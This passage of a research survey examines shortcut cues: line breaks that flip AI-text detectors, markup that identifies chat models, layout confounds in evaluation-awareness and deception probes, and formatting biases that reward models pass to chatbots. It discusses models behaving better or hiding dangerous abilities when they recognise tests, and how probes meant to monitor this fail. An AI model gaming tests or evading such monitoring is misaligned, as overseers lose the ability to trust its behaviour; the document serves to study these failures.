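| COLING-2025, arXiv | 0.423 / +0.207 | 0.347 / +0.138 | 0.115 / +0.013 |
| M4, reviews | 0.312 / +0.097 | 0.003 / +0.002 | 0.000 / −0.002 |
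| IDMGSP | −0.339 / −0.171 | −0.005 / −0.005 | 0.035 / +0.046 |
| CHEAT | −0.016 / −0.010 | 0.004 / 0.000 | 0.000 / +0.001 |

On the arXiv abstracts, giving machine-written texts human line breaks reversed a net 42% to 58% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions. In their paper's abstract, Voznyuk and Grabovoy put the share of reversed decisions at 20–27%, but those figures match the mean score shift in their results table. The HC3 detector recognised only 32% to 44% of the machine-written arXiv abstracts before the change, so the net reversals amount to between 14% and 21% of all of them.

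OpenAI's detector relied on formatting less. RADAR's average score on the arXiv abstracts hardly changed, but a net 5% to 18% of its correct decisions there still flipped, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy's conclusion that it did not rely on formatting at all is a little too strong. The 18% was only about 20 texts, because RADAR had recognised just 113 of the 500 abstracts in that collection.

Wrapped lines made a text look human, but their absence didn't make it look machine-written. When the researchers gave human texts the line-break profile of machine texts, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions. Adding a line break every dozen words could therefore help someone pass off a machine's abstract as their own, while a person who writes in unwrapped paragraphs is unlikely to be misclassified because of it.

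### The collection where the cue is reversed

IDMGSP is a good control because its line breaks are in the machine-written texts. If the HC3 detector uses line breaks as evidence of a human author, imposing the machine profile should cause more errors than imposing the human one. As predicted, the machine profile reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, while the human profile reversed 7.9%. The mean score shift was −0.171, with a confidence interval from −0.206 to −0.138.

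Neither instability in the detector nor selection bias would explain this result. A detector that was merely unstable would have reacted about equally to the two profiles. Voznyuk and Grabovoy argue that selecting the texts the detector had recognised could only have raised the net score. The mean score shift does not involve this selection. On CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same formatting, the shift was close to zero, as expected.

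The surface-only classifier's macro-F1 also predicted fairly well where the HC3 detector would go wrong. Across the ten collections, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the net share of reversed decisions, compared with 0.77 for the AUC of the four formatting features. The word-count score showed no such relationship. However, ten collections are very few for a correlation, and six of them are related. The classifier's score also doesn't show a cue's direction. It was 0.907 for IDMGSP, even though the cue is reversed there.

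### Why RoBERTa can see a line break and DeBERTa can't

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens before a language model receives it, and the model can't use anything the tokenizer discards. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, but the tokenizer for DeBERTa-v3, a similar model, drops line breaks and merges repeated spaces. If a line ends between "neural" and "network", RoBERTa receives a token for the break, while DeBERTa-v3 receives the same tokens it would if both words were on one line.

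When Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned both models on the arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa's macro-F1 was at least 0.995 on all three sets. DeBERTa's was between 0.687 and 0.773, close to the surface-only classifier's score after normalising. Much of RoBERTa's lead came from a cue that DeBERTa never received, so these scores don't show that RoBERTa is far better at recognising machine writing.

The tokenizer probably doesn't explain the entire difference. The word-count classifier also ignores line breaks, yet it scored 0.880 on the SemEval-2024 abstracts, compared with 0.711 for DeBERTa, so DeBERTa evidently wasn't making full use of the words either. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained it for only three epochs (passes through the data), and they acknowledge that a larger or better-tuned model might have done better. They found that 27 surface features beat the fine-tuned language model by 0.18 to 0.31,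 but this is partly because DeBERTa was a weak baseline. RoBERTa matched the surface features on two of the three sets and beat them on the third.

### Did the line breaks cause the failures on other collections?

Voznyuk and Grabovoy next fine-tuned each model on one collection and tested it on the other nine, leaving out test documents that nearly duplicated a training document. RoBERTa models trained on arXiv abstracts had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on the four collections outside the M4 family. A classifier that gives every text the same label gets this score on balanced data, because its F1 is 2/3 for that class and zero for the other. The models had apparently learned to do little except count line breaks.

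Normalising the texts before training raised the score on those four collections from 0.333 to 0.652. It also lowered the score on the models' home collections by about 0.225, to about 0.77, because they could no longer use the cue there. The gap between the two scores shrank from about 0.66 to 0.12. The line breaks explain most of the failure in these transfers, but 0.652 is still a poor score for a detector.

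The averages over all ten collections look much less impressive:

| RoBERTa's training | Same collection | Other collections | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original texts | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| Normalised texts | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| Reweighted examples | 0.836 | 0.657 | 0.179 |

Normalising narrowed the gap between a model's score on the collection it was trained on and its score on other collections, but about 70% of that reduction came from lower scores on the training collection and only 30% from higher scores on the others. Most of the ten collections had few formatting cues to remove, and normalising barely changed the models trained on them. It also made almost no difference to DeBERTa, which scored 0.649 on other collections before and 0.651 after.

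The gap alone is a poor measure of success. The method in the third row produced the smallest gap but also the worst scores, both on the training collection and on others. It weights each training example by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the surface-only classifier gives to the correct label, so examples that classifier can already label count for less. On the arXiv abstracts *p* was about 0.99, so almost every example had a weight near 0.01 and the models had little to learn from. On the SemEval-2024 abstracts, both RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave every text the same label. The method helped slightly where surface features were informative but not decisive, raising the average score on other collections from 0.733 to 0.748 for models trained on GPABench2's computer-science abstracts.

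Duplicates contributed little to the high scores on test data from the same dataset as the training data. M4 stores each human arXiv abstract about five times, once for each language model, so a random split puts copies of the same abstract in both the training and test sets. Keeping all copies of an abstract in the same set lowered RoBERTa's average score by only 0.005.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also found no significant correlation between how easily surface features distinguished human from machine text in a collection and how much worse detectors trained on that collection did elsewhere. The rank correlation was −0.16 for the 27 features and −0.24 for the four formatting features.

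This seems to conflict with the result for the arXiv models, but the average gap may hide their failure. A RoBERTa model trained on M4's abstracts is also tested on the abstracts from SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025, where counting line breaks still works. Its success there offsets its collapse outside these related collections. Models trained on collections without a formatting cue can also transfer badly for other reasons, such as new topics or a new generator. The negative result therefore shows that the surface score does not predict transfer in general, but line breaks could still be the cause of a particular failure.

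*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) uses attribution to look for the causes of such failures. Its detectors also did very well on their own benchmarks but failed on new domains and generators, and SHAP scores showed which linguistic features they relied on. Those features are only possible causes until a test such as normalising confirms them.

### The same detectors on RAID

Two years earlier, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had built a much larger benchmark, *RAID*, with over six million machine-written texts in eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry. According to Voznyuk and Grabovoy, Dugan and colleagues noticed formatting cues in it, such as numbered lists in generated recipes and regularly spaced line breaks, but estimated that these had little effect on detection.

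Dugan and colleagues' own tests show that the effect depends on the detector. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine-written texts it caught. They repeated this after 11 kinds of small edit, including paragraph breaks between half of the sentences, extra spaces between some words, and invisible zero-width spaces around every letter. The table includes the three detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested and Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models and needs no training examples.

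| Detector | Unedited | Paragraph breaks | Extra spaces | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HC3 detector | 44.8% | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's detector | 59.1% | 56.9% | 45.2% | 99.9% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 73.7% | 66.1% | 82.2% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 99.1% |

The HC3 detector nearly stopped working when the texts had paragraph breaks or extra spaces, while RADAR's performance hardly changed. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found the same order with different texts and a different edit, and this agreement makes their result more convincing.

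A likely reason the two papers disagree is that none of the detectors in *RAID* was trained on its data. If generated recipes contain numbered lists more often than human ones, that helps only a detector that has learned the pattern, and an existing detector could have learned it from other data only by chance. By contrast, in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition in which entrants trained on RAID, several detectors caught over 99% of the machine-written texts while flagging 5% of the human ones. The best existing detector had caught 85.0%. The entrants' detectors may have learned real differences in style, formatting cues or both, and a surface-only classifier trained on RAID would help to tell which.

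### Invisible characters and innocent writers

The last column of the table is misleading. Binoculars and OpenAI's detector appear almost perfect when zero-width spaces are added, but Dugan and colleagues suspect that the characters make a detector give every text the same label. *RAID* has no placebo edit to check this, but human texts with the same characters can be used instead.

*NormDetect* (2026) applied RAID's 11 edits to 1,000 human documents, with thresholds meant to keep false positives to at most 1%. Binoculars exceeded that limit when the human texts contained zero-width spaces, so it was reacting at least partly to the characters themselves. The NormDetect detector, which normalises each text first, stayed within the limit for all ten edits that preserve the writer's wording. Nine produced no false positives, and inserting paragraph breaks produced one.

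Every detector shown exceeded the limit on the eleventh edit, in which a language model paraphrased the documents. These are hardly false positives in the usual sense, since a machine chose the wording. For the other edits, normalising text before detection protects people whose writing picked up odd characters from a website or word processor. Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend normalising even earlier, before a benchmark is released, and publishing a surface-only score with the data.

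### Which model wrote it, judging by markup alone

Line breaks left over from a download are accidental, but language models also have their own formatting habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how recognisable these habits are. They collected 11,000 responses from each model to the same set of prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. They then kept only the Markdown elements (bold, italics, headers, numbered lists, bullet points and code blocks), replaced all other text with "xxx", and trained the classifier again.

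The models fell into three groups: five commercial chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude, four small open models trained to follow instructions, and the base versions of those four, which were trained only to continue text.

| Classifier's input | Chat models | Instruction-tuned models | Base models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full response | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Markup only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
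| Words only, without markup or punctuation | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Markup alone was enough to identify the right chat model almost three times in four. ChatGPT, for instance, often put the key point of each list item in bold, while many of Claude's responses had no bold text or headers. Base models tend to write plain text, so their markup was much less useful for telling them apart. These formatting habits therefore seem to come mainly from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

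In the third row, a classifier given no markup did almost as well on the chat models, so the markup was also largely redundant. Measuring how much the full-response classifier relied on markup would take a controlled edit, such as reformatting one of Claude's responses with ChatGPT's style of headers and bold text.

Unlike the arXiv line breaks, these differences came from the models rather than from how someone collected the texts, because all the models in a group answered the same prompts. Whether they count as a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose. Bold text is fair evidence that a response came from ChatGPT, unless the user asked for different formatting. When Sun and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to answer in plain text, the models did so, and a classifier trained on the new responses was still 91.4% accurate. But a classifier that had learned only the markup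 could not have told these responses apart, and it would have the same problem with text from a website that strips formatting.

Changes in wording can cause a similar problem. *CrisisFake* had a language model rewrite its own factual disaster posts in more emotional language. The same model wrote both versions, so an authorship detector should have scored them alike, but the one trained on disaster posts scored them differently.

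## Question layout and probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it than it would with real users, or hide abilities that its developers would consider dangerous. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that asking the model whether a prompt looks like a test, the obvious way to measure this ability, itself suggests a test.

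A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its written reasoning is not enough either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%). Researchers therefore tried linear probes, which read the model's activations and need no answer from it.

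### How the first probes worked

Nguyen and colleagues built their best-known probe from pairs of texts that differed in one answer. A typical pair asked the model whether it knew it was undergoing an evaluation, and answered "(A) Yes" in one text and "(B) No" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at the answers, averaged each group and subtracted:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{test}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}.$$

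The result *v* is a direction in the model's activation space. A new prompt's score is how far its activations point along *v*, averaged over its tokens.

Nguyen and colleagues' probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in a set drawn from the Situational Awareness Dataset with an AUC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.584 and a count of special characters gave 0.598, and they concluded that the probe was not simply exploiting spurious correlations. When they ran it on four sets of deception tests, the share of prompts it classified as tests ranged from 37% to 100%, which they took as a sign that such tests look artificial to the model.

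Those baselines were too weak to support the first conclusion. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts, and it reached an AUC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones are real user requests, so the word "choices" indicated a test and "write" indicated ordinary use. The word classifier was trained on these prompts' labels and the probe was not, so this result doesn't prove that the probe relied on layout. But a probe that detected only multiple-choice questions would also do well on this set. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it misclassified some users' maths questions as tests.

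### Crossing context with layout

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with the same four-cell design as the 37-feature contests. Context is whether a text comes from a test or from a user who wants help, and format is whether it has a rigid benchmark layout or is free text. The usual training data fill only two of the four cells, with benchmark questions in one and chat messages in the other.

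The benchmark questions came from MMLU and ARC, which are largely multiple-choice, and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The chat messages were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For the third cell, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions. For the fourth, Devbunova used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning.

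Length alone could have helped distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, because the median question had 248 characters and the median message had 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and matched those in each bin with an equal number of chat messages of similar length, which left 1,076 texts per class.

The probes were logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The standard probe trained only on the two usual cells, and the paired probe trained on all four. The table shows the share of each cell that each probe classified as tests from layer 24 activations.

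| Cell | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Test, benchmark layout | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, conversational | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, conversational | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User request, benchmark layout | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the four cells weighted equally, the standard probe was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its predictions almost always followed the layout, and the results at the other layers were nearly identical.

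Benchmark questions are also more formal than chat messages, so Devbunova had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user requests in an academic tone without giving them a benchmark layout. The standard probe classified almost none of the rewritten requests as tests, so formality alone did not trigger it.

DeepSeek-V3 had also introduced an error in some rewrites by filling in the answer to the question. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. Real benchmark prompts leave the answer blank, so the filled-in answers probably made the rewrites look less like the tests in the training data and hid part of the effect of layout.

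### Were the standard probe's answers mistakes?

The labels in this design record where a text came from, which a reader can't always tell from the text. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and DeepSeek-V3 turns this into a question with four lettered options. Someone who saw only the result would reasonably take it for a test question, and a model might too. The 94.5% shows that layout is enough to trigger the probe, but the probe may still have been right about how the model represented the prompt.

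The MuTual cell has the opposite problem. The dialogues in *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020) are adapted from English listening exams for Chinese students, and the test is to choose the right reply from four. Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, which removed the candidate replies and left nothing to test. In one of these lines, a waiter tells a customer that she has forgotten her phone. A probe that classified none of the lines as tests may therefore have been right.

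### Did training on all four cells repair the probe?

The paired probe did far better, and Devbunova concludes that it learned to recognise context. But each cell has its own source or rewriting process, so the probe could have learned to recognise those instead. It could get nearly everything right just by distinguishing MuTual from ShareGPT, and real benchmark questions from DeepSeek-V3's imitations.

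Neither would be hard. MuTual consists of simple spoken English. Its lines are also shorter than the ShareGPT messages, because the length matching covered only the two usual cells. The instructions for the multiple-choice rewrites required a fixed layout with headings for the question and the options, and language models often change more than they were asked to when they rewrite a text.

Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random fifth of the data from the same four cells. As with the newsgroup headers, a random split can't reveal this kind of shortcut. Dataset identity has misled researchers in the same way with classifiers of malicious prompts.

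In the one test on new sources, Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks of harmful requests, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result also counts against the repair. Missing many of the prompts would be understandable, since a bare harmful request can look like something a user typed, but a probe that had learned what tests have in common should have caught at least some. A held-out-source test with several new benchmarks and chat collections would be fairer.

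Devbunova acknowledges that the study covers one model and uses only linear probes, and that some of the datasets are proxies. The claim is that probes trained on the usual data can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's data with other models and methods in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. When they asked models directly whether a prompt was a test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.491 on this data and 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. The best of 32 model runs reached 0.622. The labels may explain some of this failure, for the reasons above.

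They also tested probes on ten Gemma models, using directions built from separate contrasting prompts. The four cells were not used to build these probes, so the probes couldn't have been fitted to differences between the sources, yet they still had AUCs of 0.631 to 0.752. That is better evidence of a real signal than the paired probe's score. But these figures are for each model's best layer, and the averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60.

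### Probes from matched prompts

Another way to keep a probe from picking up layout is to build it from prompts that have the same layout. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts, with the same task in both versions. They told the model in one version that it was talking to a real user, and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models they tested, the probe had an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

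Matching the pairs removes the confound from the probe's construction but not from its test. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's scores on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, with its scores on real chat messages from WildChat, and they acknowledge that the two sets differ in topic, style and length. They think surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe's direction because the pairs were closely matched. That is reasonable, but a direction only slightly aligned with one of those differences can still separate the two sets.

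Pushing the activations towards the evaluation end of the direction made three of the four steered models talk more about being tested, with peak increases of about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes. On individual prompts, though, the probe's score hardly predicted whether a model would mention a test. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every case, and for four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

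### The direction depends on the prompt

Heidari and colleagues used one of many possible ways to announce a test. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. In one pair, the first text described a session monitored by an oversight team, and the second described a private chat between the model and an ordinary person. The tasks that followed the two texts were byte-for-byte identical.

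Noël compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built with the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different framings, the cosine was 0.37. The probe's direction thus depended heavily on how the researcher announced the test.

The choice also affected whether probe scores appeared to rise or fall with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that they rise, while *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found the opposite trend. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël found a positive correlation with size for 21 of the 36 pairs and a negative one for 15, with values from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each pair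 gave much the same trend on separate halves of the test prompts, and two more model families also showed trends in both directions.

Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. That share depends on the set of framings, but it was also small in the two other families.

Noël also asked how well a meaningless direction would score. Studies in this line often report

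$$\max_{\ell}\,\bigl|\mathrm{AUC}_\ell - 0.5\bigr|,$$

the largest distance from guessing over all layers ℓ. This flatters a probe in two ways: a direction that gets the classes backwards counts as a success, and the probe gets dozens of attempts, one per layer. To measure the effect, Noël took the published training pairs from the 2026 study of model size and randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as the test. The new directions could carry no consistent information about evaluation, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. A comparison with 0.5 is therefore much too lenient when the classes are as easy to separate as they are in this test set.

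### Prompt choice in deception probes

Probes for deception also depend on the prompts used to build them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, told a model to be honest or deceptive, then made it state the same fact in both cases. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens.

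The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than features of the content. The variance figures alone can't establish that, because a probe that responded to incidental wording in the instructions would also give different scores when the instructions changed.

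Their other tests partly support the idea. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and generated examples of each. Each kind's own probe beat a generic probe in 12 of the 16 cases, but was among the three best probes in only 8. These examples also came from telling the model to deceive, in different words, so the probes may partly have recognised the meaning of an instruction. On one set of lies told under pressure, the generic probe had an AUC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and the best specialised probe reached 0.697.

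### Using the model's own judgement as the label

Most tests of evaluation-awareness probes label prompts by their source, which doesn't show whether the model recognised them as tests. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get the label from the model instead. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then checked whether probes built on the original model could predict when the sign would appear.

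Four probes built from contrasting prompts had median AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets. One of them, apparently based on the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used, scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but below 0.5 on the other three. The high score means little because every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. The best of the ten probes tested, trained on passages of reasoning that mentioned a test, had a median AUC of 0.661.

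The section sign is an imperfect label too. The trained model added it to 99.7% of its replies to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of its replies to HarmBench requests. Its training examples included the sign for benchmark prompts but not for chat messages, which could have taught it to rely on layout. But the original model showed a similar tendency. Its reasoning described the prompt as a test question in 34.5% of MMLU cases and 0.5% of HarmBench cases, although it suspected an evaluation from the request's intent in 14% of HarmBench cases. Models may recognise many tests by their layout. If so, a probe that responds to layout partly tracks the model's recognition of tests, but it will miss cases where the model recognises a test by its purpose.

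## Bold text, lists and length in reward models

Layout can also affect *reward models*, which judge how good an answer is. A reward model is usually a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person, or sometimes another language model, has chosen the better one. They then train a chatbot to write answers that get a high reward. If bold text raises the reward, the chatbot will learn to use more of it.

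### How a habit becomes part of the score

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability. If *r* is the reward, the probability that someone prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ for the prompt *x* is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

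The choices don't come with reasons. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, the training data for several open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could see nothing but structure would fit these choices best by giving every structured answer a bonus of

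$$\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64.$$

Some structured answers probably won because they were also more complete, but all structured answers get the bonus. Between two otherwise equal answers, the structured one gets the higher reward every time, although annotators chose it only about two times in three. A real reward model's score also depends on the wording, so its bonus for structure may be smaller, but even a small bonus is enough to rank one of two equally good answers higher.

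### A few hundred pairs can create the bias

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured such bonuses directly. For each formatting pattern, they collected 200 answers that contained it, made a copy of each without it, and had several models choose between the two versions. A model with no preference would pick the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often three reward models and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, picked it.

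| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe FsfairX as unbiased on emojis, but a rate of 15% means it is strongly biased against them. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favored bold text less than the original did but favored lists more.

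Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference. They removed every pair containing the pattern from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. The model picked the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51.0%. They then added pairs that differed only in the pattern, always marking the formatted answer as better. Adding 0.7%, at most about 500 pairs, raised the rate to 88.0% for bold text and 77.5% for lists. The same number of ordinary comparisons would probably have had less effect, because only the format could explain the choice in the added pairs, and the test pairs were of the same kind.

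The bias grew when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to train chatbots. Training increased the use of bold text and lists even with the reward model from the filtered data. The increase was largest when the chatbot repeatedly wrote new answers, had them scored and trained on the results. After one round on 20,000 prompts, a chatbot trained this way was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts with answers prepared in advance, and later rounds increased the bias further. Their explanation is that adding formatting is easier than improving the content.

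### Why one rewrite is not enough

Removing the asterisks around a bold word leaves the wording unchanged. Turning prose into a list or making a short answer longer requires rewriting, which researchers usually do with a language model. Even when instructed to change nothing else, the model tends to correct spelling, smooth the grammar or adjust the tone, and those edits may change the reward.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for a rewriter's unintended changes by rewriting twice. Suppose a reward model gives an untidy prose answer 2.0 points, and adds 0.3 for a list and 0.5 for tidy grammar. The rewriter tidies the grammar whatever it is asked to do.

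| Version | List bonus | Grammar bonus | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original prose | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Rewritten as a list | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| The list rewritten as prose | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Comparing the list with the original gives an effect of 0.8, which is far too high. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives 0.3, the right answer, because both versions now have tidy grammar. In general, if *R* is the reward and Re(*y*, *w*) is the answer *y* rewritten to have the feature (*w* = 1) or lack it (*w* = 0), the estimate for an answer that starts without the feature is

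$$\delta = R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\bigr).$$

For an answer that starts with the feature, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. An untidy list would score 2.3 in the example and its prose version 2.5, so a single rewrite would suggest that lists lower the reward by 0.2. The double rewrite again gives 0.3. (The placebo edits for line breaks work on the same principle, since both versions of the text have been through an edit.)

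Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. FsfairX gave one of these reviews a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect is the difference between the original and the first rewrite, −2.0. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and is zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

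The method assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. If the rewriter in the example also added details worth 0.2 whenever it made a list, and dropped them whenever it made prose, the double rewrite would give an estimate of 0.5. Length is particularly hard to isolate because nobody can lengthen an answer without adding something. Bharadwaj and colleagues' sample pair for length starts with a sentence saying that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, so it has more information and jargon as well as more words.

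Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers gives. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

### Comparing reward models with people

Even a correct estimate of a bonus doesn't show whether the bonus is too large, because people may like the feature too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared reward models with human judges on five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature, following the method of Reber and colleagues. Three people then chose between the two rewrites by majority vote.

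Let Δ*sᵢ* be the reward of the version with more of the feature minus the reward of the other version, and let *hᵢ* be 1 if most people preferred the version with more of it and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\mathrm{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\bigr|.$$

Skew is how often the model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. A model can have the same skew as people and still often differ from them, if it scores the longer answer higher on different questions than they do.

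Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time. That looks like a severe bias, but people preferred it about as often, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about 13% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. (The paper's appendix gives the wrong instruction for undoing the structure, one about removing flattery. This is probably a misprint, since people would hardly have preferred one version so consistently if both had been structured.)

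The models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time. The human votes were noisy. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length comparisons that produced a majority, compared with 42% for structure. But such noise would pull the human figure towards 50%, so it can't easily explain why people favoured shorter answers. The result also fits reasonably well with that of Reber and colleagues. The models' 60% is only a mild preference, and it stands out mainly because people leaned the other way.

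Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models had exaggerated small imbalances in their training data. The training data does favor structure and jargon, though annotators chose the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The explanation is weaker for length. The link between length and human choice was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people usually chose the shorter answer, so the models' preference for longer answers must have come at least partly from something else.

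### Three attempts at repair

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on up to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, so that the feature was now associated with rejected answers.

The repair lowered the skew toward longer answers by 15.2 points, to about 45%, but it did not clearly make the models better at choosing the answer people preferred. Disagreement with people on length fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. For structure, where the models had matched people from the start, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though that change is also within the margin of error. The repair worked best on jargon and vagueness, lowering disagreement by 17 points for jargon and 23 for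 vagueness.

GPT-4o had rewritten only the rejected answers in these training pairs, so a reward model could learn a different shortcut and mark down anything that reads like a GPT-4o rewrite. That wouldn't explain the lower skew, since both answers in every test pair were GPT-4o rewrites, but it could affect the model's scores elsewhere. The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed.

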